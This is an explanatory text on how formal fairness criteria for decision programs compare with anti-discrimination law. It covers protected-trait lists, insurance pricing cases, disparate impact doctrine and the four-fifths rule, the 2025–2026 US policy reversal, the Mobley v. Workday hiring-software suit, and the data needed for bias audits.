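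The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this problem intersectionality in 1989. Atrey (2015) argues that combined identities create disadvantages that are partly shared and partly unique. A Black woman may face some obstacles that Black men also face, some that white women also face, and some that neither group faces. Safiya Noble found that internet searches for "Black girls" returned mostly pornography (cited in the Encyclopedia). Checking results about Black people and results about women separately might have missed this.

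Noninterference copes well with combinations. If it holds for race and for sex separately, then

P(Black, woman, u) = P(white, woman, u) = P(white, man, u),

where the first step changes only race and the second only sex. A program that satisfies both conditions can't single out Black women by reading those two inputs. Equal approval rates and equal error rates have no such property, so an auditor has to check the combinations one by one. Their number grows quickly. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, and 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten in each, so that a single decision could change a group's approval rate by more than ten percentage points. The auditor has to leave some combinations out or merge them, and has to decide which.

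Courts also have to choose which characteristics to protect. In a case that Wachter discusses, David Parris's pension scheme would pay a survivor's pension to his civil partner only if the partnership had begun before he turned 60. He couldn't have met that condition, because the law did not recognise civil partnerships before then. The rule affected him because he was both gay and of a certain age. The European Court of Justice found no discrimination on either ground alone, and declined to recognise a new category that combined them.

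## How law lists protected inputs and which dependence it forbids

Legislators have to list the protected traits, a choice philosophers can leave open. For example, David Parris lost his pension claim because EU employment law lists age and sexual orientation as separate grounds. Legislators also decide which decisions the law covers and what kind of dependence on a listed trait is unlawful. These choices vary by country, sector and date.

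### Four lists

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and it binds member states when they apply EU law. The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers work, services, education and housing, among other things.

| | Title VII | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Article 21 | Equality Act |
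|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sex, religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No (separate act) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | No (separate act) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Not named | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | No | Yes | No | Married people and civil partners |
| Income from public assistance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Language, property, political opinion | No | No | Yes | Not named |

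The three American and British lists are closed. Article 21 forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, so the grounds it lists are only examples.

Laws that name the same characteristic can also protect different people. The credit act protects both single and married applicants, but the Equality Act protects only people who are married or in a civil partnership. The US law on age discrimination in employment protects workers aged 40 or over, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that an employer may favour older workers over younger ones. Noninterference would forbid preference in either direction.

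US lending law has a separate rule for age. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system but may not count it against an applicant who is 62 or older. The mixed loan program, which requires a higher credit score from applicants over sixty, would break this rule. A program that required a higher score from applicants under 25 might be lawful.

The lists of protected inputs change over time. When Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, it covered only sex and marital status. Congress added race, religion, age and income from public assistance in 1976. Title VII still doesn't mention sexual orientation, but in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer who fires someone for being gay discriminates because of sex. Colorado's 2024 AI law had a much longer list, including limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status, and it covered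 both different treatment and unequal effects. In 2025, legislators postponed the law past its original effective date of February 2026.

### Sex and age in insurance

The rules can depend heavily on the sector, as insurance shows. In 2004, the EU adopted a directive against sex discrimination in goods and services. It required member states to ban different insurance premiums for men and women, but allowed states to make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The exception had no end date. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged a Belgian law that applied the exception to life insurance.

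The European Court of Justice ruled on 1 March 2011 that the exception would be invalid from 21 December 2012. The directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance premiums. The court therefore held that an exception that could last indefinitely defeated the directive's aim and was incompatible with the Charter, but it did not find that the statistics were wrong.

Suppose claims cost an insurer €400 a year for the average woman and €600 for the average man. With equal numbers of each, the insurer breaks even by charging everyone €500. Women then pay €100 more than their average cost. If enough women cancel their policies that 60% of the remaining customers are men, the price must rise to €520.

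Insurers still price by age, even though Article 21 lists sex and age in the same sentence. The two are treated differently because the EU has a directive against age discrimination in employment but none for insurance, so the court had no equivalent rule on age to hold the legislature to. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, also gave a reason of principle. Sex, like race, is inseparable from a person and beyond their control, and unlike age it doesn't change naturally over a lifetime. On this view, age-based pricing is easier to accept because a young driver who pays a high premium can expect to pay less later. That reasoning is weaker for someone who first needs travel insurance at eighty. In the UK, the Equality Act lets financial firms use age if their risk assessments rest on relevant information from a source they can reasonably rely on.

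The ruling largely did not restrict proxies. The European Commission's December 2011 guidelines still allow motor insurers to charge more for powerful engines, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. Insurers may not base prices on a driver's height or weight.

This has an odd result in the earlier car insurance example. EU law forbids the program that used the driver's sex, although it was the only counterfactually fair one, and probably allows the one that looked only at engine power and overcharged a calm man. In insurance, then, the law follows noninterference where it conflicts with counterfactual fairness.

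The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result for workplace pensions in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department required women to contribute almost 15% more than men because women live longer on average. The Court held that this violated Title VII, which protects individuals, since many women die younger than the average man. But Title VII applies only to employment, so the decision did not stop insurers from taking sex into account in policies they sold directly to the public.

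### Disparate treatment and the ban on using an input

Title VII forbids employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" a listed trait. In *Manhart*, the Court asked whether the employer would have treated a person differently but for that person's sex. This test is close to noninterference. If an employer's program subtracts points from women's scores, the employer has a disparate treatment problem even if nobody there dislikes women.

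A decision can violate either the ban on disparate treatment or noninterference without violating the other. A bank that chooses postcodes in order to exclude Black borrowers commits disparate treatment, but a program that reads only the postcode satisfies noninterference for race. Courts look at why the bank chose the input, as the Supreme Court did with the preference for veterans in *Feeney*. A program has no motives, so courts must examine the motives of the people who built, bought or configured it. If a learned program reconstructs race without anyone wanting it to, there may be no discriminatory intent.

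The law also permits some uses of a protected input. Title VII lets an employer select by sex, religion or national origin when the trait is reasonably necessary for the job, but never by race. For disability, the law can require the dependence that noninterference forbids. For example, an employer may have to give a disabled candidate extra time in a test. Under the Equality Act, treating disabled people more favourably than others is not discrimination against the others.

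An auditor can refute noninterference with two invented applications, but a court usually requires proof that the decision harmed a real person.

### Disparate impact and permitted inputs

In the 1960s, the Duke Power Company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded more Black than white workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that a claim now has.

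1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first two steps resemble conditional demographic parity, with business necessity determining what belongs in T, the set of permitted inputs. The law firm Parsons Behle (2026) gives the example of a requirement that employees be able to lift 100 pounds. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a warehouse job, and 70 of the men and 20 of the women can lift that much. If the job involves 100-pound loads, this ability belongs in T. Everyone who has it passes and nobody else does, so men and women with the same ability pass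 at the same rate.

Now suppose the heaviest load is 50 pounds, which 90 of the men and 60 of the women can lift. Only the ability to lift 50 pounds belongs in T. Among people who have it, 78% of the men pass but only 33% of the women do, and the employer has no justification for the gap.

British and EU law have a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. Under the Equality Act, the employer must show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A court that weighs proportionality may put fewer inputs in T than one that asks only whether a practice is useful.

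The legal claim challenges a particular practice, while the formal criterion applies only to final decisions. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that these promotion rates were no defence, because the test had still excluded individual Black candidates who failed it.

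Conditional parity also doesn't cover the third step of a claim, because a table of one program's decisions doesn't show whether another program would predict job performance as well with a smaller gap. To find out, someone has to build and test alternatives. This can be easy with learned programs, because a developer can train many versions on the same data and compare them. The law might therefore require more of a program that already meets the formal criterion.

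The mathematics and the law diverge most on remedies. The 1991 act forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, which rules out the simplest way to equalise approval rates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), white firefighters in New Haven outperformed others in a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results for fear of a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would have lost such a claim. An employer has more freedom to design a better test before anyone takes it. The 1991 act also allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, not for disparate impact.

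### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which address how large a difference counts as a disparate impact. Under these guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In the warehouse example, the ratio is 20%/70%, or 29%, far below 80%.

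The four-fifths rule is a rough test of demographic parity and doesn't restrict which inputs an employer may use. An employer who fails the test can still defend the practice as necessary. One who passes can still lose, because under the guidelines a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is only 60%, but chance could easily produce that difference. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 84%, but chance would almost never produce so large a gap.

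The result also depends on whether we count successes or failures. An employer that hires 90% of one group and 75% of another has a ratio of 83% and passes, but it rejects members of the second group two and a half times as often as members of the first. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish these ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, but sets no minimum.

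### The American dispute over disparate impact

In April 2024, the EEOC, the Justice Department and at least seven other federal bodies pledged to enforce existing law against automated systems. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) warned that such systems can "correlate data with protected classes" and so lead to discriminatory outcomes. Federal policy reversed on 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order, as quoted by the Justice Department, says the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups.

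The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, made the most detailed case against the doctrine in an opinion it wrote for the EEOC on 9 June 2026.

1. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another.
2. Employers who may be liable for these effects will watch their racial results and make decisions in order to change them.
3. Making decisions in order to change racial results is racial discrimination.
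4. The Constitution forbids the government to pressure employers into discriminating by race, just as it forbids the government to do so itself.
5. So Title VII is constitutional only if courts use unequal effects as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose.

The opinion therefore calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional and interprets each step of a claim in the employer's favour. Under its reading, a practice need only be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. It presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job-related. The person suing would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and that an alternative would work just as well at no greater cost. The office also objects that the Uniform Guidelines are burdensome, because they list 34 "essential" items for documenting just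 one kind of study of whether a test predicts performance.

In terms of conditional demographic parity, the opinion puts almost every plausible input in T. The criterion then rules out very little.

The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court struck down a high school requirement and a general intelligence test. The office replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent and ruled against it anyway. The office has firmer support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It remains unclear whether the Court would read Title VII the same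 way.

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, defended the doctrine in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that it removes needless barriers and exposes hidden intentional discrimination. They say it forbids only unjustified effects, so an employer can defend a disparity by showing that the job requires the practice. They also say that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, and that state laws still apply.

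The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied to the opinion in November 2026. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the office misdescribes how a disparate impact claim works, that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, and that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also point out that Congress expressly wrote the test into the statute, and that the office's opinions carry no special weight outside the executive branch.

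Much of the disagreement is about how employers respond to the threat of a lawsuit. *Ricci* shows that one city discarded an exam because of race, but also that the courts already punish employers who do this without good reason. The office replies that the pressure must be strong, because the city discarded the exam even though it faced no real liability. A single case can't establish how often employers give in to that pressure, or how often they respond by dropping a useless requirement, as the doctrine's defenders want. The 1991 text supports Kim and Johnson, since its three steps never mention intent, so the office needs the constitutional argument to justify reading intent into them.

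For now, the opinion changes federal practice more than the law. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that it binds only the EEOC, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. In October 2026, the EEOC voted to drop its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent a plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though Ogletree Deakins notes that the agency had not yet issued a final rule. Rescinding the guidelines would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule but would not change the statute. Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping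 and reporting.

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and declared that the act does not recognise disparate impact, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. KPMG (2026) explains the bureau's reasoning that the act's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action. The rule took effect on 21 July. Under the bureau's rules, a bank that approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B because it looks only at income no longer has to justify that gap for a car loan. It may still have to for a mortgage, because the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

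### A test case for hiring software

*Mobley v. Workday* may show how these doctrines apply to programs that one company sells to thousands of others. Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sued the software company Workday under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination in employment. In May 2025, a federal court in California provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, the judge ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

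The opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel doesn't address the age claim, because age distinctions are not as constitutionally suspect as racial ones. Workday separately argues that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims at all. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to remove the age group's collective status and to deny class status for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the members of the age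 group.

The formal criteria assume that P in D = P(G, U) is one program and that everyone knows which decisions it made. But if each employer configures Workday's software differently, there may be hundreds of versions of P, each with a different approval gap. The applicants need to show that the software itself is a single practice with a common effect. That would be easier if the same feature lowered older applicants' scores whatever the employer's settings.

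### Collecting the trait in order to test for it

To compare approval rates between groups, an auditor has to know which group each applicant belongs to. A test that changes the name on an invented résumé doesn't require this information, and neither does a proof from the program's code. But neither method shows how the program treats real applicants whose other inputs are proxies for race or sex.

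US rules require mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and sex but generally forbid lenders to ask about them for most other consumer loans. Regulators have sometimes estimated race from surnames and addresses instead. Errors in these estimates tend to hide disparities. Suppose two groups of equal size have true approval rates of 60% and 30%, and the estimate assigns 20% of each group to the wrong one, regardless of the decision. The measured rates are then 54% and 36%. If it misassigns 40% of each group, the measured rates are 48% and 42%. Their ratio is 87.5%, so a program whose true ratio is 50% passes the four-fifths rule.

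In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports on workforce race and sex that private American employers with 100 or more employees have filed for decades. Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein note in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* that the proposal would also end related recordkeeping duties. According to Seyfarth, Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal defended the data as necessary for finding disparate impact, and the chair, Andrea Lucas, responded by citing the Justice Department's opinion. If unequal effects matter only as evidence of intent, the government has less reason to collect figures on them. But the opinion still allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and those statistics also require records of who belongs to which group.

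In the EU, the main obstacle to testing for bias is privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on this list, so a company can test a hiring program for sex bias much more easily than for ethnic bias.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, process these sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from third parties, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission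 proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. An employer who buys a hiring program could then check its effects on actual applicants, whereas the developer may have only the training data.
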